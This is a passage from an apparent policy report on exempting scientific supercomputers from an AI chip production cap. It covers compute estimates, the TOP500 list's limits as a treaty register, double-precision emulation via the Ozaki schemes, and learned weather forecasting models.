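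The amount of hardware a cap would leave depends as much on the base year as on the percentage cut. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A 90 per cent cut from the latest year's output would leave about 2.65 million H100-equivalents, half of what the industry sold in 2024 and twice what Epoch counted for 2023. A 90 per cent cut from 2024's output would leave only 530,000. Public purchases at the upper estimate would take all of the 530,000, and the five machines' average would take 7 per cent.

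Replacing only the existing capacity of the five machines would take less, about 25,000 H100-equivalents a year if each machine lasts six years, or 0.9 per cent of the 2.65 million. A yearly quota of that size would not have covered El Capitan in the year its laboratory bought it, so laboratories would need to save unused quota or borrow against later years. The planned Solstice machine at Argonne, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the B200's generation, would take about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or ten years of that quota.

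A quota that kept purchases at current rates would also keep the current distribution between countries. The three American machines hold 77 per cent of the five machines' capacity. Other governments would probably object to such a formula, and China would get no credit for LineShine, which uses only CPUs.

### Use and risk

None of these figures shows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so a chemist's simulation on Microsoft's cloud counts as Microsoft's capacity. Every accelerator in JUPITER counts here as scientific, even while it trains a language model. In September 2026 Epoch began a separate database of which AI developers use computing capacity, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) treats ownership and use as separate questions. For example, Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic,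 a rival AI developer, as its user.

El Capitan has only about 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity, but at 40 per cent utilisation it would reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the Institute's proposed ceiling, in under a week. The same chips spread across a thousand campuses would be far harder to use for one run, but the count of H100-equivalents would be the same.

An Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, twice as many as all five scientific machines together. Epoch finds that the number at the largest single site doubles every seven months. A government with access to such a site would gain little from diverting its weather centre's chips, but for a government without that access, a single exempt machine could be the best way to train a large model.

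## The TOP500 list as a register of large machines

An exemption for scientific machines needs a list of the machines it covers. The closest existing list is the TOP500, which has ranked the fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It includes most of the famous public machines, but submission is voluntary and most AI companies don't take part, so the listed machines probably have only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

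### How a machine gets on the list

The list began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. According to TOP500, its organisers made a second version that November and found the changes so informative that they carried on. They rely on figures from owners and manufacturers. An owner runs the HPL benchmark and submits the score with a description of the machine. The benchmark checks its answer by substituting it back into the equations, and the organisers can reject a result, but they do not normally visit a machine to count its chips.

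Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) compile the TOP500 list and also publish it as a data file. Each entry has fields for the site, town, country, year, sector, number of cores, measured and peak speed, and power. The chips and interconnect appear only in a line of free text, and no field gives the number of accelerators. Among the entries for the 19 fastest machines in June 2026, four lack a power figure and three lack a town, and the entry for Microsoft's Eagle lacks both.

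The file also gives the size of the problem each machine solved, which allows a rough check. El Capitan solved a set of 24.8 million equations. At eight bytes per number, the matrix fills 4.9 petabytes, or about 110 gigabytes for each of the machine's 44,544 accelerators. Each accelerator has 128 gigabytes of memory. An owner who exaggerated one figure would have to exaggerate the others to match.

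Owners want to rank high, so checks like this guard against exaggerated results. Under a cap, some owners would want their machines to look small, which they could do by running HPL on only part of each machine. The organisers accept partial runs. JUPITER, for example, first appeared in June 2025 with 793.4 petaflop/s from an unfinished system.

Anyone who knows the chips can work out roughly how many accelerators a machine has, because the core count includes both CPU cores and the GPUs' multiprocessors, which are blocks of arithmetic units. Each GH200 in JUPITER has 72 CPU cores and 132 multiprocessors, 204 in all. Dividing JUPITER's 4,801,344 listed cores by 204 gives 23,536 chips, exactly the published number. The same method does fairly well on other machines:

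| Machine | Accelerators implied by the core count | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 63,744 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 44,544 |
| Frontier | 38,416 | 39,424 |
| Alps | 10,400 | 10,752 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,040 | 5,448 |

It also gives 14,400 H100s for Eagle and 13,736 MI300As for HPC7, the newer of Eni's two machines in the top ten.

### What the list leaves out

By this method, the 19 fastest machines, which account for 11.7 of the 18.7 exaflop/s on the June list, hold about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Eagle performs about 39 trillion operations a second on HPL for each H100. If the other 481 machines did all their work on H100s at that rate, they would add about 180,000, for a total of about 400,000, or 0.9 per cent of the roughly 43 million H100-equivalents in the world. The true total could be lower, because many of the smaller machines have no accelerators, or higher,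 because some have newer chips with more AI capacity for the same HPL score.

The total is a little below half a million, the lowest estimate for publicly owned machines alone. Either the list misses many public machines or that estimate, which assumed rapid growth since March 2025, is too high.

Most of the missing capacity belongs to companies. xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 GPUs, is not on the list. At Eagle's rate per chip, it would score 7.8 exaflop/s, three and a half times LineShine's score. A company gains little from submitting such a cluster, because the test interrupts paying work and competitors can infer the cluster's size from the score.

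The second large gap in the list is its coverage of Chinese centres. China had 173 systems on the list in November 2021, 46 in June 2025 and 18 in November 2026. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), a report on the November 2025 ranking, China no longer takes part but is "known to have several" exascale-class systems. Outsiders know of these machines mainly from research papers by scientists who used them. LineShine's addition in June 2026 closed part of the gap, but its entry gives 2025 as the installation year, so the machine existed for at least several months before it appeared on the list.

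Some centres refuse on principle to submit their machines to the list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, as one of them. The centre has long argued that HPL is a poor guide to how fast a machine runs real scientific programs. These centres may still run HPL when they test a new machine, so a treaty body that asked for the scores could probably get them without much extra work.

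An entry on the list is not always what an inspector would count as a separate machine. South Korea's new HANGANG system and its CPU-only companion, for example, are two entries. Cloud machines are even harder to count, because the owner can connect thousands of nodes for a benchmark and rent them out separately the next day. Core42, a cloud company from Abu Dhabi, has a machine in Buffalo that is listed as American, and the entry does not show who rents it.

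Ranking by double precision also puts the machines in the wrong order for a treaty about AI. Eni's older machine, HPC6, is eighth and Core42's is 18th, with a third of the HPL speed, although both have a little over 5,000 H100-equivalents. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, is ninth although it has no accelerators. SoftBank's CHIE-4 came 17th on HPL in November 2025, but StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) lists it fifth on the mixed-precision benchmark, with 3.3 exaflop/s. That benchmark would be a better basis for a register, but few owners submit a score for it.

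### Why so few machines were new in November 2026

The list of 16 November 2026 has the same top ten as the June list. TOP500 (2026) counts 27 new systems, the fewest ever. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on a Chinese finance site, gets 28 by counting every machine that first appeared on this list. HANGANG, the fastest new system, ranks 12th.

*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) relays the organisers' explanation from the American site Network World. The organisers think new hardware increasingly goes into large AI clusters. They also see a shift from capability systems, built for the largest single calculations, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once.

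This is a plausible account of where the chips are going. But showing that AI companies are crowding out scientific buyers would require evidence that laboratories tried to buy machines and failed. The list contains no such evidence, and several other causes would also lower the number of new systems.

Turnover began to slow long before the AI boom. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the change to 2008 and links it to the end of Dennard scaling. Until then, each generation of smaller transistors had also used less power, so a new machine could be much faster without using more electricity. Once the gains shrank, owners had less reason to replace a working machine, and some delayed spending while they waited for exascale technology. In July 2015 The Next Platform (2015) described the replacement rate as far lower than usual, and TOP500 (2020) reported a record low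 in November 2020.

Service life gives a way to test how much of the decline this explains. If machines stay on a list of 500 for L years and a new edition appears every six months, then

new systems per list = 500 / (2 × L)

The systems that dropped off the list in November 2026 had been on it for 5.4 years on average. For a list of 500 systems published twice a year, that implies about 46 new systems per list. The two previous lists had 45 and 43. In 2018, when each list had 133 or more new systems, the implied stay was under two years. Systems staying on the list longer therefore accounts for most of the fall in new systems since 2018, but not for the latest drop, from 43 to 28 in November 2026.

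Commercial owners are also submitting fewer systems. 东方财富网 reports that the number of industrial systems fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 five years later. Only two of the 28 newcomers are industrial, while 17 of the 28 machines that dropped off were. The number of non-industrial systems therefore rose by 15 in this edition, which would not be expected if science could no longer get hardware. Some of those systems belong to cloud companies and are listed under "Others", but 24 of the newcomers are in the research or academic categories. Of the 28 newcomers, 23 use accelerators, and half use chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and which AI companies also buy.

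Public purchasing is uneven as well. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that nine of the top 25 machines were new. The November 2024 list gained nearly three times as much capacity as the November 2025 list because American national laboratories were replacing their largest machines. The Next Platform attributes the weak 2025 list partly to upgrade and funding cycles, and notes that the US Department of Energy is paying for nine more machines over the next few years. If those machines arrive on time and at full size, the low count in November 2026 will look like a gap between two rounds of purchases. Delays or reductions caused by a chip shortage would be much better evidence of crowding out than anything on the list so far.

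Even if AI demand has done little harm to scientific buyers so far, it could do more under a production cap, because manufacturers could no longer make more chips to meet it.

### What a treaty register would need

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement shows how far the TOP500 is from a register that inspectors could use.

| | TOP500 | The Institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
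| Machines covered | The 500 fastest that owners submit | Every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Chips | Type in free text | Serial numbers where they exist |
| Changes of location | No notice | 14 days' notice before a chip moves |
| Updates | Twice a year, if the owner sends new figures | Every 90 days |
| Checking | Review of submitted results | Inspection |

The 500th machine in November scored 2.857 petaflop/s, about what 73 H100s would score at Eagle's rate per GPU. The university group with 48 H100s would therefore not make the list, even though the draft would require it to register. Machines also leave the list when faster ones arrive, so the 28 that dropped out in November may all still be running. A treaty body would need to track them until someone dismantled them.

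An inspector would also want more detail about the interconnect. The entry for Frontier names its network, Slingshot-11, but doesn't include the bandwidth between nodes or whether the network extends to other machines in the building. Without that information, it is hard to decide whether two clusters are really a single cluster, which matters for any limit on cluster size.

Compulsory reporting would close many of these gaps, because companies, Chinese centres and the University of Illinois would all have to declare their machines and fill in every field. The United States already publishes the site, chip type, core count and power draw of El Capitan, a nuclear weapons machine, so declaring that much should not be an obstacle, although declaring serial numbers might be. But a government could still leave out a secret site or report half the chips at a known one, and only inspections or other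 intelligence would reveal it.

Old editions of the list could help with the second problem. Owners submitted the figures in them before the cap, when they had no treaty limit to evade, so inspectors could compare those figures with later declarations. If the American register omitted Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan at Livermore, anyone who checked it against the June 2026 list would notice. The comparison would help little with company clusters that were never listed.

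Voluntary submission would work better for a list of exempt machines than for a general register, because laboratories that wanted extra chips would have a good reason to submit, including centres that now ignore the TOP500. The difficulty would be keeping out machines that do not qualify. The TOP500's sector labels ("Research" for JUPITER, "Industry" for Eni's machines) would not solve this. They describe the owner rather than the work, so they have the same weakness as an exemption by owner.

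## Tests of double-precision arithmetic on AI chips

To exempt scientific hardware from a production cap, negotiators would need a chip that runs simulations well but trains AI badly. Most new accelerators do the reverse, because chipmakers now give most of the silicon to low-precision arithmetic. Programmers can still get double-precision results from these chips by combining many low-precision operations. Tests show that this works for large matrix products, but many simulation programs do little matrix multiplication. The chip AMD is building for scientists will probably match an H100 at AI training.

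### Double precision on recent chips

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations a second. The double-precision column uses the chip's fastest double-precision units, without emulation.

| Chip | Double precision | 16-bit | 16-bit speed divided by double-precision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 2,500 | 1,900 |
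| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 120 |
| AMD MI300A | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 2,520 | 32 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | about 1,150 | 4 |

NVIDIA publishes the Rubin figures. The double-precision speeds of the B200 and B300 come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), a study by AMD engineers. HMC-Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* gives the double-precision speed of the MI355X. The MI430X's 16-bit speed is an estimate based on the chip's 4-bit speed, which AMD gives as 9,200 trillion operations per second. The estimate assumes that 16-bit arithmetic is eight times slower than 4-bit, as AMD lists for the MI455X.

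Between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed quadrupled while double-precision speed halved. Most of that loss is in the matrix units. Briefly's *How Nvidia is using emulation to turn AI FLOPS into FP64* puts Rubin only one trillion operations a second below the H100 on the ordinary units, which most simulations use. The B300 has only about 3 per cent of the B200's double-precision speed.

AMD has split its newest generation of chips between the MI455X, for AI companies, and the MI430X, for national laboratories and government AI projects. The MI430X has 58 times the double-precision speed of the MI455X and a little under a quarter of its 4-bit speed. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* that customers cannot buy the MI430X until 2027.

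### Cutting numbers into slices

Emulation means building a high-precision result from several low-precision operations. For matrix multiplication, the main method is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012. It works because computers can multiply and add small whole numbers without rounding. The matrix units of many AI chips multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the results in a 32-bit total, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains. That total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products.

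The program first scales each row of the left-hand matrix and each column of the right-hand one, so that the numbers within each row or column have the binary point in the same place. It then cuts every number into slices of a few bits, multiplies the slices exactly, shifts the results into place and adds them.

The same method works in decimal. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit whole numbers and must multiply the row (31.42, 27.18) by the column (14.14, 17.32). Splitting each number at the decimal point gives leading slices (31, 27) for the row and (14, 17) for the column, and trailing slices (42, 18) and (14, 32).

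| Slices | Sum of products | Divide by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading × leading | 31 × 14 + 27 × 17 = 893 | 1 | 893 |
| Leading × trailing | 31 × 14 + 27 × 32 = 1,298 | 100 | 12.98 |
| Trailing × leading | 42 × 14 + 18 × 17 = 894 | 100 | 8.94 |
| Trailing × trailing | 42 × 14 + 18 × 32 = 1,164 | 10,000 | 0.1164 |

The four contributions add up to 915.0364, the exact answer. Leaving out the last one saves a quarter of the work and gives 914.92, an error of about 0.01 per cent.

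With s slices per number there are s² pairs, but many of them affect only digits too small to keep. The first slice on the left needs all s slices on the right, the second needs only the first s − 1, and so on down to one:

products = s + (s − 1) + … + 1 = s(s + 1) / 2

A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, and an 8-bit integer holds seven bits and a sign, so eight 8-bit slices can represent the number. Multiplying two numbers split this way takes 64 products of slices, or 36 if the least significant ones are left out. Even with 36, the method saves time only if a chip does 8-bit arithmetic more than 36 times as fast as double precision. The ratio is about 30 for the H100, which is too low, and 112 for the B200.

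Researchers have moved the scheme to new types of hardware as chips have changed. Świrydowicz and colleagues trace it from ordinary processors to 16-bit matrix units in 2020, and then to 8-bit integer units in a 2024 paper by Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, adapted it to 8-bit floating-point units, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends it to 4-bit units. If a chipmaker dropped one low-precision format, that would probably not stop emulation for long.

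### Using remainders instead

A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses the Chinese remainder theorem and needs only one matrix product for each of a set of small divisors. Under the theorem, if no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, the remainders from dividing a whole number by each of them identify it uniquely among whole numbers smaller than the divisors' product.

Take the row (12, 23) and the column (31, 14), with divisors 9, 10 and 11. The true answer is 12 × 31 + 23 × 14 = 694, but the machine works only with remainders:

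| Divisor | Row | Column | Sum of products | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (3, 5) | (4, 5) | 37 | 1 |
| 10 | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | 14 | 4 |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (9, 3) | 12 | 1 |

A number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by both 9 and 11 is one more than a multiple of 99. Of the candidates below 990 (9 × 10 × 11), only 694 ends in 4.

For double precision, the divisors have to cover much larger numbers. The product of two 53-bit whole numbers takes up to 106 bits, and adding up 4,096 of those products takes up to another 12. Divisors just below 256 contribute nearly eight bits each, so the program needs 15 or 16 of them. With 16 divisors, it computes 16 low-precision products instead of 36.

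The number of products sets a ceiling on speed:

emulated speed ≤ low-precision speed / number of products

A B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so with 16 divisors it can emulate at most 281 trillion double-precision operations a second, seven times its native double-precision speed. Real programs get less because splitting and reassembling the numbers also takes time.

The original Ozaki-II scheme runs on integer units, which Nvidia has also cut back. The B300 does only 330 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) therefore presents a version for 8-bit floating-point units, which AI companies use heavily and Nvidia has kept fast.

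### Speed and accuracy in tests

Świrydowicz and colleagues ran Ozaki-II on three accelerators, using free software from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. They multiplied square matrices of different sizes and averaged 50 timed runs. The table shows native speed, then emulated speed, in trillions of double-precision operations a second. Emulation used 8-bit floating-point units on the GB300 (a B300 with a CPU attached) and integer units on the other two.

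| Rows and columns | MI355X | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 / 7 | 27 / 8 | 1.1 / 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 66 / 66 | 35 / 74 | 1.1 / 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 / 124 | 36 / 131 | 1.1 / 64 |

Emulation slows down the multiplication of small matrices but speeds it up for large ones. Doubling the width and height of the matrices takes eight times as much multiplication but only four times as much splitting and reassembly, so this overhead becomes a smaller share of the work as matrices grow. The GB300 has hardly any double-precision hardware, but with emulation it comes close to the H100's native peak of 67 teraflops on large matrices.

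The same study compared emulated and native matrix products for condition numbers from 1 to 10^17. A matrix's condition number measures how strongly small errors in the input can affect a result. With enough divisors, the emulated and native products agreed closely across the whole range. The emulated results were also identical, bit for bit, on all three accelerators, while native results differed slightly from one to another. A scientist replacing native arithmetic with emulation would want close agreement, but it does not prove that the answers are correct, because native arithmetic can also go wrong.

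NVIDIA (2026) has since added Ozaki-II to cuBLAS, the library most programs use for matrix arithmetic on its GPUs. NVIDIA reports 147 trillion operations a second on the GB200 (a B200 with a CPU), 3.9 times the native speed, and 175 trillion on Rubin, 5.5 times the native speed. Programs that already call cuBLAS can use Ozaki-II without code changes. A safeguard called Automatic Dynamic Precision estimates how much precision the inputs need before the multiplication starts, and switches to native arithmetic if emulation would be unsafe or slow.

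Nvidia also tested two scientific programs that do a lot of matrix multiplication. A coupled cluster calculation, which finds the energy of a molecule's electrons, ran 1.4 times as fast overall on the GB200 and twice as fast on Rubin. These gains are much smaller than those for matrix products alone because the other steps ran no faster. Letting some steps use less than double precision raised the gains to 3.5 and 5 times. For BerkeleyGW, a materials program that uses complex numbers, Nvidia reports gains of 3.9 and 6.6 times over native matrix products. Part of these gains comes from a separate method that halves the number of real multiplications in a complex one.

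AMD's and Nvidia's measurements agree reasonably well, though both companies have products to sell. AMD's engineers got up to 131 trillion operations a second from the B200 with 16 divisors and 175 trillion with 12, and Nvidia's result of 147 trillion is between those two figures.

### AMD's objections

AMD's main objection to emulation is that few simulations multiply large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled 11 programs in 47 configurations, including codes for molecular dynamics, neutron transport and explosive fluid flow. Matrix products made up most of the work in only one, the HPL benchmark. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10 per cent of scientific computing. AMD repeated that figure while promoting the MI430X at a supercomputing conference in November, according to *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026).

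That percentage may be unrepresentative, because AMD's engineers chose the programs and left out the quantum chemistry and electronic structure codes that Nvidia tested, which are among those that gain most. A better estimate would weight each program by the machine time it uses at real centres. Programmers can also rewrite code to suit the hardware. Lockwood's *Ozaki scheme* describes an Nvidia method for simulating fluids that replaces Fourier transforms, a standard tool for such problems, with emulated matrix products. Still, the list includes several very common kinds of simulation, and emulation seems unlikely to help most of them.

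Nvidia's supporters reply that many of these programs are limited by memory speed, so they do not need fast double precision. That depends on the chip. Dividing a chip's double-precision speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do for each byte it fetches. A program that needs more operations per byte than that is limited by arithmetic instead of memory. The threshold is about 10 for the MI355X, 1.5 for Rubin and 0.2 for the MI455X. Of 131 program steps that Świrydowicz and colleagues measured, about 50 would become limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and roughly 100 on the MI455X.

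A program limited by arithmetic is not necessarily slower than before. A step that does one operation per byte could reach 8 trillion operations a second on the MI355X, where memory limits it, and about 20 trillion on Rubin, which has much faster memory. Rubin is slower than the MI355X only when a step needs more than about four operations per byte. The MI455X could not exceed 5 trillion operations a second, so the one-operation-per-byte step would run slower on it than on the MI355X. AMD's argument is therefore much stronger against accelerators like the MI455X and B300 than against Rubin.

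The result can also be inaccurate when the numbers in one row differ enormously in size. The true product of the row (1,000,000, 0.001) and the column (0.000001, 1,000) is 1 + 1 = 2. If the program keeps only six digits, counted from the largest number in each, both small numbers become zero and the answer is 0. Native floating-point arithmetic avoids this error because it stores a separate scale for each number.

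Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this with random matrices. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native results stayed the same, but emulated results lost accuracy as the range of powers widened, and were plainly wrong once it reached about 2^-34 to 2^34. This is a serious failure for emulation with a fixed number of divisors. But the test used RIKEN's software, which does not check its inputs the way cuBLAS does, so it does not show that cuBLAS would return a wrong answer. cuBLAS might have to use native arithmetic instead, which would be very slow on a B300.

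Emulation also departs from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It includes special values such as infinity and "not a number", the result of an invalid operation like 0/0, and it distinguishes positive from negative zero. Whole numbers, which the emulation is based on, have no built-in way to represent these. In an exchange reported by Dataconomy, AMD's Nicholas Malaya warned that small discrepancies could spread through a calculation. Nvidia's Dan Ernst replied that most scientists don't care about the sign of zero, and that Nvidia has added algorithms to catch the other special values.

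They also disagree about memory. In AMD's tests, two matrices with 40,960 rows each and their product took up 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation raised the total to between 100 and 120 gigabytes. Ernst replies that the increase applies to one operation at a time, not to the whole program, and that typical matrices take up only a few gigabytes. He is probably right about most jobs, but some simulations already fill the memory, so even a temporary increase is a problem for them.

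AMD's and Nvidia's plans differ less than their arguments do. TechBriefly (2026) reports that AMD is exploring emulation on the MI355X. Nvidia has announced Rubin HPC, a separate chip for simulation. The chip is due in 2028 and will speed up calculations on sparse data and grids, which emulation does not help, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026). Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's double-precision speed.

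### Consequences for an exemption by hardware

The better emulation works, the weaker the case for exempting a separate science chip from the cap. A chemistry group that gets good results from Rubin would want the same accelerators as an AI company, and would need a quota or some other rule to get them. Emulation would hardly help weather centres make the same switch, because their models do little matrix multiplication.

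Emulation would also make simulations harder to distinguish from AI training. An emulated simulation consists mainly of 8-bit matrix products, so it could not run under the precision limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. An inspector who allowed those products would also allow the arithmetic that AI training uses.

A rule based on double-precision speed would fail differently, by underrating some AI clusters. The TOP500 does not accept HPL scores obtained with the Ozaki scheme (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*). A cluster of 10,000 B300s could therefore score at most 13 petaflop/s, about 1/75 of JUPITER's score, despite having more H100-equivalents.

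Negotiators could instead exempt chips with a low ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed. A limit of eight would exempt the MI300A and the MI430X but no Nvidia chip in the table. However, the ratio doesn't measure how powerful a chip is. The MI430X performs 1,150 trillion 16-bit operations a second and would count as 1.16 H100-equivalents, so this rule would exempt a capable AI chip. AMD (2026) says that Discovery, the machine due at Oak Ridge in 2028, will use MI430Xs for large-scale AI training as well as simulation.

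The MI430X makes more sense than Rubin under a quota measured in H100-equivalents. Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, notes that AMD projects an HPL speed of about 66 per cent of the chip's peak. That is 190 trillion operations a second, or about 164 trillion per H100-equivalent. Rubin's emulated speed is 175 trillion operations a second, or only 43 trillion per H100-equivalent. AMD's figure is a projection and Rubin's covers only matrix products, but a laboratory with a fixed quota could apparently do about four times as much double-precision work with the MI430X.

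### A chip with only double precision

A manufacturer could go further and sell a chip with no fast low-precision arithmetic at all. The H100's peak speeds give a rough estimate of how much this would slow AI training. The H100 can do 67 trillion operations a second in double precision and 989 trillion in 16 bits, so training in double precision would take about 15 times as long as in 16 bits. It would take about 30 times as long as in 8 bits. A training run that takes three months in 16 bits would take nearly four years in double precision. The slowdown could be larger, because each number would take up four times as much memory as a 16-bit one.

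Programmers could recover part of the loss by reversing the Ozaki idea and packing several small numbers into one large one. For example, 4,003 × 5 = 20,015 contains both 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 5 = 15. One double-precision multiplication can do the work of two or perhaps three small ones, which would cut the 15-fold penalty to between five- and eightfold.

Faster double precision would reduce the penalty further. A version of the MI430X with only its double-precision units would do 288 trillion operations a second, and an H100 does about 3.4 times as many in 16 bits. At half of peak speed, a machine with as many of these chips as JUPITER has accelerators would reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days, even without packing. If its chips had the H100's double-precision speed instead, the machine would take about 15 days.

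Removing the matrix units might be a better design. The MI455X does 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix units but 315 trillion on its ordinary ones, so without matrix units it would train AI about 16 times more slowly. If AMD's survey is right that most simulations depend on the ordinary units, those simulations would lose little. The quantum chemistry programs that gain most from emulation would lose a great deal, and so would laboratories that want one machine for both simulation and AI.

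## Forecast trials and the hardware weather centres need

Weather centres can use accelerators for two kinds of forecasting. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the air, which takes a supercomputer with either CPUs or GPUs. Learned models predict the weather from patterns in past weather, and one accelerator can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute. The best learned models now beat the leading physics-based ones in most trials, but they learn from data that physics-based models helped to produce and usually need a physics-based estimate of today's weather to start from. Under a production cap, a centre could therefore forecast well with very few accelerators if it kept a large CPU machine, though climate modellers would find it much harder to do without accelerators.

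### Forecasting with physics

At every time step, a physics-based model works out how the wind carries warm or cold air from one cell of its grid to the next. In its simplest form, the calculation is

new temperature = T − (u × Δt / Δx) × (T − T_upwind)

where T is the cell's temperature, T_upwind is that of the neighbour the wind blows from, u is the wind speed, Δt is the time step and Δx is the width of a cell. If the wind blows at 10 metres a second, the cells are 10 km wide and a step lasts 100 seconds, the air moves a tenth of the way across a cell. A cell at 15°C with an upwind neighbour at 12°C therefore cools to 14.7°C. A real model does similar sums for wind, pressure and humidity, and adds approximate formulas for things smaller than a cell, such as most clouds.

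This update takes about four operations, but the processor must move four numbers, or 32 bytes in double precision, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. GPUs help mainly because their memory is much faster than a CPU's. Weather forecasting does not always need double precision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, switched its operational forecasts to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021.

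Moving a weather model to GPUs means rewriting much of its code, and few services have done it for their daily forecasts. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, began forecasting on GPUs in 2016 and moved to the ICON model on the Alps supercomputer in 2024. ECMWF has worked for years on a GPU version of its model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). But the main machines that ECMWF, Britain's Met Office and the US National Weather Service brought into operation between 2022 and 2025 run their physics-based models on CPUs. A cap on accelerators would not stop these services from replacing those machines with similar ones, unless it also covered CPUs.

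Climate modellers have gained more from GPUs. In 2023 a US Department of Energy team ran a global atmosphere model with 3.25 km cells on Frontier and simulated more than a year of climate per day of computing. The 1.25 km ICON simulation of the whole Earth system used 20,480 of JUPITER's GPUs and simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. At that speed, a 30-year climate projection would take about 75 days and a ten-day weather forecast about 100 minutes. The forecast would be nearly fast enough for daily use, but no weather service has a machine that size to itself. An ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes, would need the same amount of computing for each forecast in it.

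### Learned forecasting

A learned model contains no equations of motion. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes an early success from Google DeepMind. The GraphCast model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at each of about a million grid points.

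The model was trained on 39 years of global weather data, from 1979 to 2017. Training adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the mean squared error between its predictions and the actual weather. It began with forecasts of a single six-hour step and had reached twelve consecutive steps by the end.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the high-resolution version of ECMWF's physics-based model, on weather from 2018, a year left out of GraphCast's training data. They measured both models' errors for 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). GraphCast had the smaller error in 90.3 per cent of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, above the weather. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU, while HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer but used a finer grid.

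GraphCast is trained to minimise mean squared error, which pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of 35°C is always wrong by 5 degrees, so its mean squared error is 25. A forecast of 40°C is right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees otherwise, so its mean squared error is 50. This averaging makes GraphCast's weather maps look blurred. To test whether blurring explained the result, Lam and colleagues blurred both forecasts by whatever amount reduced their errors most. GraphCast was still more accurate in 88 per cent of the comparisons, so blurring did not explain its lead on average weather, but averaging matters a great deal for forecasts of extremes.

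DeepMind's later model GenCast avoids the problem by producing an ensemble of forecasts, each showing one possible future in detail. In the example, about half the forecasts would show 30°C and half 40°C.

Weather services have started to use learned models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF began using its own learned model, AIFS, for operational forecasts in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It reported that AIFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones up to 20 per cent better than physics-based models and used about a thousandth of the energy. The US National Weather Service followed in December 2025 with a model built on GraphCast. This model needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing of its physics-based counterpart, but its first version was worse at predicting how strong cyclones would become. The US service also runs a combined ensemble, half learned and half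 physics-based.

### The hurricane trial

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding trial so far. The researchers trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. They settled the design using storms from 2022, then tested the model on storms from 2023 to 2025, retraining it for each test year only on data from earlier years. They used forecasts that were six hours old because a forecaster would have had only those at the time.

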